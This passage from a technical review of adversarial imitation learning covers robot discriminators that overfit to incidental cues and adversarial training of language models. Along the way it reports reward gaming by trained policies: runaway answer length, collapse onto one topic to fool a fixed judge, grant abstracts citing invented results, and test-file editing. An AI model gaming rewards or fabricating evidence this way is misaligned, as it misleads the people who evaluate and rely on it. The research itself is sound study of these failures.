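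TRAIL scored higher than the human demonstrators with the extra blocks on the table and, separately, with the mismatched gripper. The score counts steps in the goal condition, so part of this advantage may come from finishing sooner. When the researchers combined both changes, TRAIL took longer to learn but still clearly beat GAIL, which made no progress. TRAIL also reached the demonstrators' level on lifting, stacking two blocks, stacking a banana and inserting a block, where nobody had deliberately added a cue.

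Using anywhere from 1 to 20 early images worked well on the two tasks the researchers checked. Results slowly declined with more images, presumably because later ones begin to show useful behaviour. Running a random policy in both the demonstrators' set-up and the robot's, instead of using early images, worked about as well, but it requires continued access to the place where the people made their recordings.

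TRAIL's main limit is that someone has to know where to find images that differ only in irrelevant ways. Żołna and colleagues accept that such images may not exist for some tasks, such as those where the irrelevant differences change over time. Early images also show only what is present from the start. If an operator habitually hesitates halfway through a task, the first ten images contain no trace of it, and TRAIL cannot correct for it.

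### Stopping before success

The second remedy keeps the discriminator unchanged but changes the data it receives from the policy. If successful episodes force the discriminator to rely on incidental cues again, the policy's data should contain few successes. Żołna and colleagues therefore cut episodes short. At each step they compare the discriminator's score with the median score of the episode so far, and once the score has been above the median for ten steps in a row, they end the episode and start a new one.

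The rule then keeps images of a lifted cube, the one feature that matters, rare in the policy's data. These images remain common in the demonstrations, so they keep earning a high reward.

GAIL with this rule reached human performance on three tasks with the smaller of the two arms: lifting a cube, putting it in a box and stacking it on another. Stopping every episode after a fixed number of steps could also work very well, but the best number differed between tasks. Stopping according to the true task score worked best, though a robot learning from demonstrations wouldn't normally have that score. Early stopping alone was not enough on the harder tasks. It did worse than TRAIL, which uses both remedies, on all four tasks without deliberate cues, and failed completely at inserting a block.

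### What general-purpose regularisation can't do

The usual answer to memorisation in machine learning is regularisation, a family of techniques that limit how closely a network can fit its training data. One of these is data augmentation, which here meant randomly cropping, rotating and recolouring the images, adding noise and sometimes dropping one of the cameras. Żołna and colleagues measured its effect as the best score, out of 200, that each method reached in its first 12 hours of training:

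| Task | Method | With augmentation | Without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lift | GAIL with early stopping | about 165 | about 115 |
| Lift | TRAIL | about 155 | about 165 |
| Lift, extra blocks | GAIL with early stopping | about 30 | about 5 |
| Lift, extra blocks | TRAIL | about 180 | about 10 |

With the extra blocks, neither augmentation nor constraining sets worked alone. Spectral normalisation, which limits how sharply a network's output can change with its input, improved GAIL slightly, but GAIL still failed when the extra blocks were present. Putting a small discriminator on top of a fixed, randomly initialised image network made the cues harder to pick up. With early stopping added, this beat cloning on the task with extra blocks but still performed clearly worse than TRAIL.

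The discriminator must extract the red cube's position from the image to detect whether the arm has lifted it, and the same ability lets it extract the blue block's position. Regularisation can make the network smoother, smaller or less certain, but it doesn't specify which block the task concerns. It can even make the problem worse when the cue is simpler than the task feature, as a gripper's colour is simpler than a successful grasp. A heavily restricted network will then detect the cue but not the grasp. A person has to supply the missing information, which in TRAIL they do by choosing the images for the constraining sets.

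### Pauses, stopping times and failed attempts

Regularisation helped in the one large study that included human timing. For the door and hammer tasks, Orsini and colleagues had recordings of both people and a trained policy, so the two can be compared directly.

Idle pauses in demonstrations can mislead a policy that acts on the current state alone. Suppose an operator always holds still for 10 steps and then reaches for the handle. In that state, 10 of the 11 recorded actions are "do nothing", so a policy that matches these frequencies moves with a probability of 1 in 11 at every step. It waits 10 steps on average, but because it doesn't track how long it has waited, it is still motionless after 30 steps in 6% of attempts. A discriminator that receives single state-action pairs cannot detect this difference, since the policy's action frequencies match the operator's.

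Because the operators chose when to stop, some recordings are longer than the policy's fixed 200 steps and others are shorter. In the door task, the simulator's score is highest when the door is fully open, but a person might stop slightly before that, so a faithful imitator would score lower. Some of the hammer recordings have such low scores that Orsini and colleagues suspect the operator never drove in the nail. They could not easily check this because the dataset stores what a policy would observe, not the full state of the simulator.

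To compare design choices, they drew the settings for each training run at random and checked how well the best runs with each option performed. Smaller discriminators and lower learning rates worked better with human recordings, and regularisation helped more. The researchers take this as a sign that the quirks of human recordings are easier to overfit than those of a trained policy.

Spectral normalisation was among the best regularisers on every task except the two with human data, where a loss called PUGAIL did better. Ordinary training labels everything the policy does as "not a demonstration", whereas PUGAIL treats the policy's output as unlabelled, a mixture that may already include good behaviour. Concern about mislabelling good behaviour also led Żołna and colleagues to stop episodes before the robot succeeded.

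On most tasks with synthetic demonstrators, the discriminator did better when its input included actions as well as states, but with human demonstrators it did better with states alone. Orsini and colleagues suspect that the mismatch in length causes this. The policy has to make much the same movement as the person at a different speed, so its actions differ even where its states match. The discriminator can exploit this difference, and the policy can't remove it.

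They offer a similar explanation for the success of −log(1 − D) with human data. An exact match may be impossible, and this reward corresponds to a divergence that stays finite when the policy visits a state that no person did. Both explanations are guesses. No experiment separately removed the pauses, equalised the lengths or discarded the suspected failures, so the results don't show which human trait caused which preference.

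### Episode length as a hidden reward

A positive reward biases the learner towards long episodes, which can make imitation fail even with a perfect discriminator. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) gives a small example.

An episode has three states, a start, a middle and a goal, and ends at the goal. The demonstrator goes from start to middle to goal. The policy goes from start to middle, back to the start, to the middle and then to the goal. An ideal discriminator fitted to this policy outputs D = 0.5 for the step from start to middle, because that step makes up half of the demonstrator's steps and half of the policy's. It outputs 2/3 for the final step, which makes up half of the demonstrator's steps and a quarter of the policy's, and 0 for the step back, which the demonstrator never takes. If the reward is −log(1 − D), using natural logarithms, the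 rewards for these three steps are 0.69, 1.10 and 0, respectively.

With a discount factor of 0.99 per step, the total reward is 1.78 for the direct route and 2.44 for the detour. The discriminator correctly classifies the step back as something no demonstrator does, but the formula cannot give a reward below zero, and the detour adds another step with a reward of 0.69.

Kostrikov and colleagues also tried an untrained discriminator, which output 0.5 for every input. With this constant positive reward, a simulated one-legged hopping robot, whose episode ends when it falls, reached about a third of the demonstrator's performance. That was better than behavioural cloning, and it used no demonstrations. A good result with this reward is therefore weak evidence that the discriminator has learned anything about the demonstrator.

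The bias arises because standard training assigns zero value to the time after an episode ends. The AIRL formula can give positive or negative rewards. Early in training, however, the discriminator easily distinguishes the policy's clumsy attempts from the demonstrations, so most rewards are negative and the policy may learn to end its episodes quickly.

The correction gives the time after the end a reward of its own:

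1. Add an absorbing state, which follows the last step of an episode and leads only to itself. An extra input to the networks is 1 in this state and 0 everywhere else.
2. Append it to every demonstration and every policy episode that reaches a natural end.
3. Train the discriminator on it along with the other states, so that it gets a learned reward r_end.
4. Count that reward in the value of finishing. The last step is now worth its own reward plus γ · r_end / (1 − γ), the discounted sum of all the later ones. Kostrikov and colleagues had the learning algorithm estimate this sum, because inserting the formula directly made training much less stable.

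With γ at 0.99, redoing the three-state example this way gives 70.0 for the direct route and 69.0 for the detour, because the sooner the agent reaches the goal, the sooner it now collects the reward for having finished.

The correction made a large difference with human data. A person in a virtual-reality headset steered a simulated arm to touch one of three blocks or to push one block next to another. When trained on 600 of these recordings with the reward −log(1 − D), the robot failed completely without the absorbing state and quickly learned both tasks with it. The failure occurred because the reward favored leaving the task unfinished, though it could easily have been blamed on noisy human demonstrators.

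This bias can't explain what Orsini and colleagues found on the door and hammer tasks. Every policy episode in these tasks lasts 200 steps, so the policy can't gain by ending early or late. For the same reason, an absorbing state couldn't teach the robot to stop when the human operators did.

### Fast and slow operators

The recordings that Mandlekar and colleagues released, a collection named robomimic, allow a closer look at skill. Besides the six operators of mixed ability, who contributed 50 recordings each per task, a single experienced operator made 200. All of them steered the simulated arms with smartphones. The table compares ordinary cloning with a cloned policy that also has a memory of recent steps:

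| Task and recordings | Average length | Cloning | Cloning with memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can: one proficient operator | 116 steps | 95% | 100% |
| Can: six mixed operators | 209 steps | 86% | 100% |
| Square nut: one proficient operator | 151 steps | 79% | 84% |
| Square nut: six mixed operators | 269 steps | 53% | 78% |

The mixed group supplied 50% more recordings but produced worse policies in three of the four comparisons. Memory closed much of the gap, which is consistent with the idea that people act on more than the current state. Memory also changed the effect of poor data. Adding the two least experienced operators' recordings of the nut task to those of the two most experienced lowered the success rate from 59% to 47% for policies without memory, but raised it from 66% to 73% for policies with memory.

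None of these methods uses a discriminator. Besides forms of cloning, Mandlekar and colleagues tested offline reinforcement learning, which learns from recorded data with success labels. On the can task, one such method, BCQ, scored 75% to cloning's 65% with machine-generated recordings, but 63% to cloning's 86% with the mixed human ones. This reversal agrees with the warning from Orsini and colleagues about drawing conclusions from synthetic demonstrators, and comes from a different family of methods.

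The least experienced operators took nearly twice as long on the nut task as the most experienced, and a recent reanalysis suggests that policies trained on their recordings did worse on that task mostly because they were slow too. Guo, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *The Relative Value of Demonstration Data*, trained cloned policies with memory on each group's 100 recordings and let them run past the usual limit of 25 seconds. At 25 seconds, the policies trained on experienced operators succeeded in 55% of attempts and the others in 35%. At 100 seconds, the figures were 57% and 52%. On the can task, most of the gap between the groups remained however long the robot had.

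Pauses explained little of the extra length of the inexperienced operators' nut recordings. These were 1.93 times as long as the others, and still 1.81 times as long after Guo and colleagues removed every step in which the arm was almost still. The inexperienced operators moved slowly throughout, so a discriminator that receives speeds or actions could identify them from almost any moment of a recording, including moments when they are doing nothing wrong.

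Slow operators also fill more of the dataset. In an even mix of recordings from both groups, the inexperienced pair supplied 66% of the training samples. Mixing also made the recordings less useful. On the nut task, the even mix needed 13% more recordings than the value of each group alone would predict. With 100 recordings and 100 seconds, it did worse than the inexperienced operators' recordings alone, at 47% against 52%. Drawing every recording equally often did not remove this effect. Guo and colleagues consider it consistent with other researchers' explanation that people who work at different speeds supply conflicting actions for the same situation. These experiments again involved only cloning, so it is unclear whether mixing would affect an adversarial learner in the same way.

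### Adversarial imitation in 2025 and 2026

Recent work more often uses discriminators that ignore actions and has begun to handle human movements that a robot can't copy, but it has done less to test the effects of operator skill. None of the four projects below compares discriminators trained on operators of different ability, and two of them probably or certainly used synthetic demonstrators.

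Zhu and Wang (2026), in *TAD*, trained a large model that turns camera images and instructions into robot actions, using a stronger model as the demonstrator. When their discriminator received both states and actions, its accuracy approached 99.8% within a few updates, and the policy's success rate stayed near its starting level of about 25%. Weakening the discriminator to 70–80% accuracy didn't help, so too much accuracy was not the only problem. In their successful runs, which reached up to 77%, the discriminator received only joint positions. These runs are weak evidence for leaving out actions, because an earlier run with the same inputs had stayed at 26% until they raised the policy's learning rate 25-fold.

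Sohm, Ramachandran and D'Andrea (2026), in *KlaskTron-IL*, tested a GAIL discriminator for a robot that plays a tabletop ball game. In recorded moments of play, they changed only the distance between the robot's peg and the ball. The discriminator always scored a closer peg as better, which is sensible, but its output ranged only from 0.50 to 0.52, and the policy played poorly. The demonstrator never commanded more than 0.2 metres per second, while the policy almost constantly commanded its limit of 1.0, and the researchers suggest that the discriminator may have separated the two by speed alone. Its accuracy of 55–60% is evidence against this, since speed alone would have let it classify nearly every step correctly. The project also has recordings of human players, but the 0.2 limit matches its synthetic player, so this result is probably not evidence about people.

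Another approach is to use the discriminator for only part of the reward. *Manipulate as Human* (2025) adds a task reward to a discriminator reward learned from video clips of people using tools. The task reward can then reward completing the task, while the discriminator rewards moving like a person.

In the main experiment of *Experience-Based Feasibility-Aware Generative Adversarial Imitation from Observation under Embodiment Mismatch* (Takebayashi, Perantoni and colleagues, 2026), a four-legged robot with a gripper had to learn to reach for an object and pick it up from 30 human recordings. People made the recordings with a device that tracks movement without a robot, and deliberately included fast reaches and steep tilts that the robot might be unable to follow. An ordinary discriminator can keep using such movements to recognise human data, much as it could use the wrong gripper colour.

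Their method trains an additional network to reconstruct the robot's own movements, then runs the human movements through it. If the network reconstructs a human movement poorly, the robot has probably never moved that way, and the movement gets a weight near zero in the discriminator's training. As the robot's range of movements grows, more of the human data counts. In simulation, with the object placed at random, the robot picked it up in 86% of trials, compared with 35% for the same kind of adversarial training without weights. On the physical robot, the success rates were 80% and 20%, from only ten trials each. The weights depend on whether the robot has made similar movements, not on their quality, so a clumsy human reach keeps its full influence on the reward if the robot can reproduce it.

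## Typos, length and formatting in text demonstrations

Unlike a robot, which can't change how its gripper looks, a language model chooses every character of its answer. In principle, it can copy any surface feature of the demonstrations, from length to typos, until that feature earns no extra reward. Researchers disagree about whether training then shifts to the content of the answers, and much of their evidence comes from demonstrations written by other language models.

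### Formatting alone identifies the writer

In *SurfacePrint*, Zhang, Ebrahimi and colleagues (2026) compared human posts from Stack Exchange and Reddit with the output of 17 language models. They reduced each text to 97 numbers describing its punctuation, blank space, Markdown (the symbols that produce bold type, lists and headings), mathematical notation and code formatting. They then trained a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees, on about 8,000 human and 8,000 machine texts.

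Researchers usually report such results as an AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the probability that the classifier gives a randomly chosen machine text a higher score than a randomly chosen human one. Guessing gives 0.5, perfect separation gives 1, and a value below 0.5 means the classifier tends to score human texts higher. The average AUROC over the 17 models was 0.983, and it was still 0.889 after Zhang and colleagues deleted every space and line break. A decision tree with only five yes-or-no tests, such as whether the text contains bold type or a typographic dash, reached 0.75.

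The newest models were among the easiest to identify. With blank space removed, instruction tuning, which turns a text predictor into an assistant, raised the average AUROC across five model families from 0.771 to 0.917. Adversarial training usually starts from an instruction-tuned model, so its discriminator has strong formatting cues from the first step.

The cues also depend on which model wrote the text. A classifier trained to separate human posts from the output of Claude Sonnet 4 scored 0.969 on a later Claude model but 0.301 on a small model from 2022. The classifier apparently rated the older model's formatting as more human than that of the human posts. A discriminator frozen after training against one policy can fail in the same way when the policy's writing changes.

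### A length reward that ran away

A discriminator that reads raw text doesn't reveal which cues it uses. Wiliński and colleagues avoided this problem by giving theirs only eight named features of each response. Their method, PARED, uses this feature map:

- scores from 1 to 10 for helpfulness and for harmlessness, which another language model assigns
- the proportions of several topics, which a statistical topic model estimates from the words
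- the length in tokens, divided by 2,048.

The discriminator is a logistic regression on 44 terms, made up of the eight features, their squares and the product of each pair. It multiplies each term by a learned coefficient and converts the sum to a probability D. The reward is log D, so the coefficients show what the reward favours.

The demonstrations were 4,000 answers to conversational prompts, half for adults and half for children. Each audience had its own discriminator, but a single policy with 3 billion parameters served both. GPT-5.1 wrote the demonstrations, so the results concern differences between two language models, not human habits.

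In one experiment, Wiliński and colleagues fine-tuned the policy on the demonstrations, then trained it against a frozen discriminator. The coefficients on length were positive (+2.57 for adults and +3.75 for children), as were those on squared length (+2.75 and +0.88). Ignoring interactions with other features, lengthening an answer from 574 to 1,480 tokens multiplies the discriminator's odds, D/(1 − D), by about 11 for adults and 8 for children.

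The mean length of the policy's answers rose from 574 to 1,480 tokens, although the demonstrations averaged 532. On held-out prompts, the frozen discriminator's AUROC for recognising demonstrations fell to 0.076. In about 92% of random pairs, it scored the policy's answer as more typical of GPT-5.1 than GPT-5.1's own answer.

With a refitted discriminator, mean length stayed near 648 tokens and the AUROC near 0.54. Each refit gave equal weight to the original data and to recent policy answers with their matching demonstrations. Wiliński and colleagues then had another language model compare the trained policies' answers with those of the original model. The table gives the share of comparisons that each policy won, leaving out ties:

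| Features | Starting point | Frozen | Refitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| All eight | Original model | 67.0% | 72.1% |
| All eight | Fine-tuned model | 58.1% | 85.8% |
| Seven, without length | Original model | 83.2% | 84.6% |
| Seven, without length | Fine-tuned model | 83.7% | 84.6% |

Refitting the discriminator made a large difference only for the fine-tuned model with length among the features, where the runaway was also strongest. Without length, a frozen discriminator did about as well as a refitted one. Removing a feature works only if someone suspects it, whereas refitting suppressed the runaway without anyone having to identify length as the problem.

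Refitting didn't make the policy fully match the demonstrations on the eight features. In runs from the original model, the measured distance between their features fell by 69%, but the discriminator could still separate them with an AUROC of 0.684. With a policy from another model family, the distance fell by only 10%. In the runs that started from a fine-tuned model, the distance grew. Those runs included the policy with the highest win rate, so its better ratings can't simply come from matching the features more closely.

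In a separate test, recognising the demonstrator was only loosely related to answer quality. Wiliński and colleagues fitted discriminators to a different model's answers and reached AUROCs of 0.833 for adults and 0.910 for children. They then used the discriminators' scores to pick the best of 16 answers to each prompt. The chosen answer beat a random alternative in 54% of comparisons for adults, statistically indistinguishable from chance, and in 63% for children. The 16 answers were often similar, so they may have differed little in quality.

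### Frozen and refitted discriminators on full text

Ye, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, saw a similar runaway with a discriminator that read the full text. Their method, Generative Adversarial Distillation (GAD), trains a small model, the policy, to imitate a larger one, here GPT-5-Chat. The discriminator starts as a copy of the policy with an extra output for a score. It learns to score GPT-5-Chat's answer to each prompt above the policy's, using the Bradley–Terry formula. The policy's reward is the score itself.

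With a frozen discriminator, the policy was writing answers of up to 1,300 tokens after about 300 steps. Chi and colleagues saw no such runaway growth in length when they refitted the discriminator, through the end of training at about 2,400 steps.

Yet Ye and colleagues' refitted discriminator didn't make the policies match GPT-5-Chat's length. On the main test prompts, GPT-5-Chat's answers averaged 329 tokens. The largest policy's answers averaged 322 before training and 439 afterwards, compared with 319 after fine-tuning alone. The other four policies' answers also ended up longer than GPT-5-Chat's and longer than they had been before training. Once the answers were longer than GPT-5-Chat's, an ideal refitted discriminator would have favoured shorter ones. Length may have been a weaker cue than others in the text. The selection of saved versions may also have contributed, since for each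 policy Ye and colleagues reported the version that GPT-4o rated highest among those of acceptable length.

A discriminator refitted only on the latest answers can also stop recognising older tricks. *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues, 2026) therefore filled half of each discriminator batch with stored answers from earlier versions of the policy, while the policy still trained only on new answers. With demonstrations again from GPT-5-Chat, this raised average ratings by 1.0 to 2.0 percentage points over GAD, depending on the policy and on which of three language models did the rating. In one run, the discriminator's accuracy fell below 50% once instead of six times.

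Stored answers also change what the reward measures, because the ideal score now compares the demonstrators' frequencies with those of a mixture of current and past output. The incentive therefore doesn't disappear exactly when the policy matches the demonstrators. Suppose demonstrators make typos in 10% of answers, the policy has reached 10% too, and the stored answers contain typos in 2%. An equal mixture of current and stored answers has typos in 6%, so D* for an answer with a typo is 0.10 / (0.10 + 0.06), or about 0.63, and the reward still favours typos. Ma and colleagues' store covers only about 16 training steps, so this lag would be short. With a store that covers the whole run, the incentive would last longer. The effect can also work the other way, as it may have with cheating in Damani and colleagues' arithmetic experiment.

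### Learning correctness from examples

Refitting the discriminator can stop a runaway without teaching the policy anything about content. *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone* (Bou, Valdes-Aleman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a refitted discriminator can replace an automatic correctness check. In its method, Reinforced Adversarial Learning (RAL), the discriminator is a separate language model that can be much larger than the policy. It reads the prompt and the final answer, but not the policy's reasoning, and outputs one token: A for a demonstration or B for policy output. The policy's reward is the probability of A, or zero if the answer is badly formatted.

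The policy learns with GRPO. For each prompt, the policy writes a group of answers, usually eight, and GRPO makes each answer more or less likely according to how many standard deviations its reward is above or below the group's average. Bou and colleagues skip most of the discriminator's updates while its accuracy is above a threshold, to keep it from getting too far ahead of the policy.

In one task, the policy multiplied two four-digit numbers. In another, Countdown-Code, it edited a small program to solve the number puzzle from Damani and colleagues' arithmetic experiment. The table shows average scores on new problems, where 1 means every answer was right. A Countdown-Code program that failed but was readable earned 0.2.

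| Training | Multiplication | Countdown-Code |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on the demonstrations | 0.005 | 0.449 |
| RAL, discriminator the size of the policy | 0.861 | 0.718 |
| RAL, largest discriminator | 0.949 | 0.878 |
| Correctness check as the reward | 0.938 | 0.858 |

The largest discriminators had about 7 times as many parameters as the policy on multiplication and 19 times as many on Countdown-Code. On Countdown-Code, policies trained with smaller discriminators stopped improving or got worse. RAL matched the correctness check only when Bou and colleagues ran it for longer than the runs it is compared with.

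A model can assess a product in a single token without calculating the whole number, because the last digit or the approximate size rules out many wrong answers. Larger discriminators' scores tracked the numerical error more closely. Such graded scores can help even where a perfect check exists. If all eight answers in a group are wrong, a right-or-wrong check gives them the same reward and the policy learns nothing from them, while the discriminator can still give the least wrong one a higher reward. Bou and colleagues suggest this is why RAL beat the check by 0.816 to 0.679 on a third task, working out a molecule's formula from a text description of its structure. Plain fine-tuning did better than both on that task, at 0.945.

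The demonstrations in all three tasks were correct answers. A computer calculated the products, and the formulas came from a chemistry dataset. GPT-5.5 wrote the Countdown-Code solutions, and Bou and colleagues removed any that failed a check. The discriminator's instructions also helped it judge correctness. For multiplication, they described a demonstration as an "exact-product reference", and for Countdown-Code, they listed the conditions for a valid solution and stated whether the policy had edited the test file. The experiments show that a large discriminator can learn to detect correctness when correctness is nearly the only difference between the demonstrations and the policy's answers, and when its instructions tell it to look for correctness.

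### Imitating scientific abstracts

In the first of two writing tasks with human demonstrations, Bou and colleagues asked only for a plausible research abstract, but all 5,000 demonstrations came from medical and biomedical papers. With a refitted discriminator, nearly all the policy's abstracts became biomedical, and their variety fell and then recovered.

For comparison, the researchers trained the same policy against a fixed model, Claude Haiku 4.5. They showed Haiku one real and one generated abstract, told it that the real ones were biomedical, and asked it to pick the real one. The policy's reward kept rising, but by the end 125 of 128 abstracts were about the effects of microplastics on Pacific oysters, a topic in ecology, not medicine. Haiku was never trained on the demonstrations, so it wasn't a frozen discriminator in the sense of PARED or GAD. The result shows how a policy can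 exploit a fixed judge, but it doesn't separate the benefit of refitting the discriminator from the benefit of training it on the demonstrations at all.

The second task was to write the abstract of a grant proposal to the US National Institutes of Health from its title alone. The demonstrations were about 20,000 real abstracts, and the discriminator had 235 billion parameters. Evaluators saw a real and a generated abstract with the same title and had to identify the generated one. People who had or were studying for a biomedical doctorate picked the wrong one in 55% of cases, up from 44% before training. Five language models picked the wrong one in 35% of cases on average, up from at most 4%.

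Neither figure measures the quality of the proposed science. Bou and colleagues noticed that later abstracts contained more coherent arguments, with hypotheses that followed from preliminary findings. But the policy was given only a title, so it must have made those findings up. One abstract that fooled all five models reports that a new treatment for kidney injury outperformed an existing drug candidate in mice. Real applicants often cite preliminary results because they have them. A discriminator that reads only the title and abstract can't check whether the results exist, so it can reward the policy for citing invented ones. The researchers propose giving real results to both the policy and the discriminator.

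### Why RARO compares answers in pairs

*Escaping the Verifier* (Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov, 2025) describes RARO, a different design for the same purpose, in which one language model serves as both policy and discriminator. The discriminator reads a demonstration and a policy answer to the same question, writes out its reasoning, and then either picks which one is the demonstration or calls a tie. It receives a reward of 1 for picking correctly and about 0.55 for a tie, so calling a tie has the higher expected reward when the discriminator's chance of picking correctly is below about 55%. The policy receives 1 if the discriminator mistakes its answer for the demonstration and 0.6 for a tie.

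An earlier version assessed one answer at a time and used the discriminator's output, 1 or 0, as the reward. As the policy's answers become more like the demonstrations, that output becomes close to random. Two equally good answers can then get opposite rewards, and the policy learns from noise. Scoring them as a tie avoids this by giving both the same reward.

Cai and colleagues removed one component at a time while training a model with 1.5 billion parameters on general mathematics problems:

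| Version | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Full RARO | 41.3% |
| Without shared weights | 39.4% |
| Without ties | 38.6% |
| Without pairs | 36.9% |
| Without written reasoning | 35.9% |
| Without stored past answers | 35.4% |

Fine-tuning reached 35.7%, and training with a correctness check reached 50.9%. Without written reasoning, the discriminator output a tie every time, so every answer got the same reward and learning stalled. Without stored answers, performance began to swing widely after about 300 steps. Cai and colleagues suggest that the policy was cycling through old tricks that the discriminator no longer detected.

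In mathematics, a pair of answers also contains information that a single answer lacks. The demonstration is the correct final answer, so if the two answers match, the policy's must be correct too, and the discriminator can call a tie without solving the problem. If they differ, it has to work out which one is correct. RARO's discriminator is therefore closer to a check against an answer key than the single-answer version was.

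RAL works without written reasoning or pairs, which seems to contradict these results. One likely reason is that RAL uses the probability of A as the reward instead of a sampled verdict. An answer with D at 0.5 always gets a reward of 0.5, so RAL avoids the noise from sampling verdicts. RAL's discriminators also learned directly from the correct labels and could be much larger than the policy. No experiment has compared the two designs on the same task with discriminators of the same size.

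Cai and colleagues also trained on about 40,000 human poems, using prompts that GPT-5 wrote for each poem. GPT-5 preferred the largest RARO policy's poem to the human one in 25% of comparisons, compared with 6% after fine-tuning. Both sets of rewards and the quality of the poems oscillated during training but trended upward overall.

### Does training move past surface cues?

Bou and colleagues argue that adversarial training works like a curriculum. Once the policy matches a superficial feature, that feature no longer helps the discriminator, which must then rely on deeper ones. Żołna and colleagues reported the opposite order in robot control, where the discriminator relied more on irrelevant details of the scene as the robot improved.

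Whether the policy can control the cue could explain both results. A language model can copy a cue until it no longer identifies the demonstrations, but a robot can't copy the position of a block it never touches. Learning improved when Żołna and colleagues started the robot's episodes from the demonstrated arrangements, which in effect copied the cue for it. The length experiment in PARED also fits this explanation, because the policy could control the length of its output and the refitted discriminator kept that length near that of the demonstrations.

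But control isn't sufficient. GAD's policies could have written shorter answers and didn't, even with a refitted discriminator.

A language model also can't control everything that may distinguish its text from the demonstrations. If demonstrations taken from web pages keep odd line breaks that a parser removes from the policy's answers, the policy can never match them. Bou and colleagues prevented this by collapsing all whitespace in both sets of abstracts. If the discriminator memorises the demonstrations, the policy can't remove that cue without reproducing them word for word. Part of the apparent conflict between results for text and robot control may therefore come from how the data were prepared. Nobody seems to have tested this explanation directly, for example by adding the same cue to demonstrations in two forms, only one of which the policy can copy.

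The evidence that training then reaches deeper features is also incomplete. RAL's strongest results are for numbers, short expressions and formulas. They show that a discriminator can learn substance when there is little style to learn first. Grant abstracts have much more room for style. The discriminator's accuracy on new abstracts repeatedly fell and recovered, while its accuracy on stored ones stayed high. This would be expected if each new trick fooled the discriminator for a while and then stopped working. But Bou and colleagues didn't identify any such tricks, and abstracts have no correct answer against which to measure progress.

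The results are less encouraging where researchers could measure both style and correctness. Damani and colleagues' bug-fixing model learned human programmers' editing style but gained no accuracy. In *Rethinking Black-Box On-Policy Distillation*, Hong, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 4 billion parameters on competition mathematics, with GPT-5.2 as the demonstrator. GAD raised its accuracy on the problems of a 2024 competition from 24.2% to 27.5%. Their own method reached 65.0% by having GPT-5.2 compare its solutions with the model's, write a list of criteria and check each new solution against them. GAD's discriminator had information about which solutions came from the model that was better at mathematics, but the policy gained little from it. The test was short, though, at roughly 530 steps (one pass through about 17,000 problems in batches of 32), whereas RAL needed 2,000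 to 4,000 steps to catch up with a correctness check.

The effect of discriminator size is also unclear. Bou and colleagues got better results from larger discriminators, but Ye and colleagues did not. Doubling the size of the discriminator for one of GAD's policies lowered the policy's rating slightly, from 50.8 to 50.5, and a similar change lowered another's from 48.9 to 47.8. Ye and colleagues conclude that the policy and discriminator should be evenly matched. RAL's rule for skipping updates may allow it to use a much larger discriminator without the policy losing its learning signal. The tasks also differ. A larger discriminator has an obvious advantage in checking arithmetic, but may just find more cues in a chat answer.

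### Typos and deeper mistakes

None of these training experiments reports how often the policy misspelled words or made grammatical errors before and after training. The idea that a discriminator reward can teach typos is an inference from two facts: the reward favours whatever demonstrators do more often than the policy, and text discriminators pick up surface features. The demonstrators in PARED and GAD were language models, which rarely misspell anything, so these experiments could hardly have shown the effect. The grant abstracts and poems are better suited to testing for it, and a first test would be to run a spell-checker on the policy's output at several stages of training.

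Such a test might find little, because a policy that almost never makes a typo has few chances to be rewarded for one. If one answer in 1,000 contains a typo, only 0.8% of groups of eight contain any. But when a typo occurs, GRPO can amplify a tiny reward for it. If the eight answers would otherwise earn the same reward, the one with the typo is about 2.5 standard deviations above the average, whether D scores it 0.2 or 0.002 higher than the others. In practice, other differences between the answers would usually outweigh a difference of 0.002.

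A discriminator that gets past spelling to substance isn't necessarily safer. Suppose people multiply numbers correctly 90% of the time and otherwise always forget to carry a digit. The policy is right 95% of the time, forgets to carry in 1% of answers and makes other errors in 4%. An ideal discriminator gives these D* values:

| Answer | People | Policy | D* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 90% | 95% | 0.49 |
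| Forgotten carry | 10% | 1% | 0.91 |
| Other error | 0% | 4% | 0.00 |

A weak discriminator that couldn't assess products would give all three the same score and would not change the policy's accuracy. A strong one would train the policy to avoid the errors that people never make and to copy the one they do make, until it was right only 90% of the time. The policy would become less accurate as it imitated people more closely, as in the example of the careful and the hasty writer.

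RAL's results on exact answers don't test this, because every demonstration was correct, so recognizing the demonstrator's answers amounted to recognizing correct ones. Increasing the discriminator's size raised RAL's multiplication score from 86% to 95%, but with human demonstrations the same increase could make the policy better at reproducing a common human mistake.

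## Why demonstrations alone do not show which habits are mistakes

Readers of the multiplication example know that forgetting to carry a digit is a mistake because they know arithmetic and assume that people who multiply want the right product. The demonstrations contain only the answers, which fit people who wanted exactly those answers equally well as people who want the right product and sometimes make mistakes.

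Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a poker hand that can be read in two opposite ways. Alice holds a full house, which only one unlikely hand could beat, but Bob has been playing very confidently. She calls, so the cards decide who gets the money. She may want the money and have worked out that she will probably win, which makes the call a good decision. Or she may be attracted to Bob, want him to win, and have concluded from his confidence that he will, in which case the call is a mistake. Watching how she plays when she knows Bob's cards would help, but only if the observer already assumes something about how she thinks.

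### Any goal fits any behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann divide an explanation of behaviour into two parts. The reward function R is what the person wants. The planner p turns wants into actions, and includes all the person's skill, biases and slips. If π is what the person does in every possible situation, an explanation fits when p(R) = π. The observer in their argument knows π completely, so more demonstrations can't help. Every reward function still fits, because a planner can produce π whatever the reward is.

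The usual remedy in machine learning is to prefer simple explanations. Suppose a writer spells every word in the standard way except one, which they always write as "definately". Here are five explanations that fit everything the writer does:

| What the writer wants | How the writer chooses words | Pair |
|---|---|---|
| Standard spelling | Follows it, but misremembers one word | (p, R) |
| Nothing in particular | Writes by fixed habit | (p_π, 0) |
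| Exactly the text they write | Always gets what they want | (p_g, R_π) |
| Anything except the text they write | Always picks what they want least | (−p_g, −R_π) |
| Non-standard spelling | Fails at it for every word but one | (−p, −R) |

Here p_π is a planner that ignores the reward and outputs π, R_π gives 1 for whatever the writer does and 0 for anything else, and p_g picks the action with the highest immediate reward. For any planner p, −p does with R what p does with −R.

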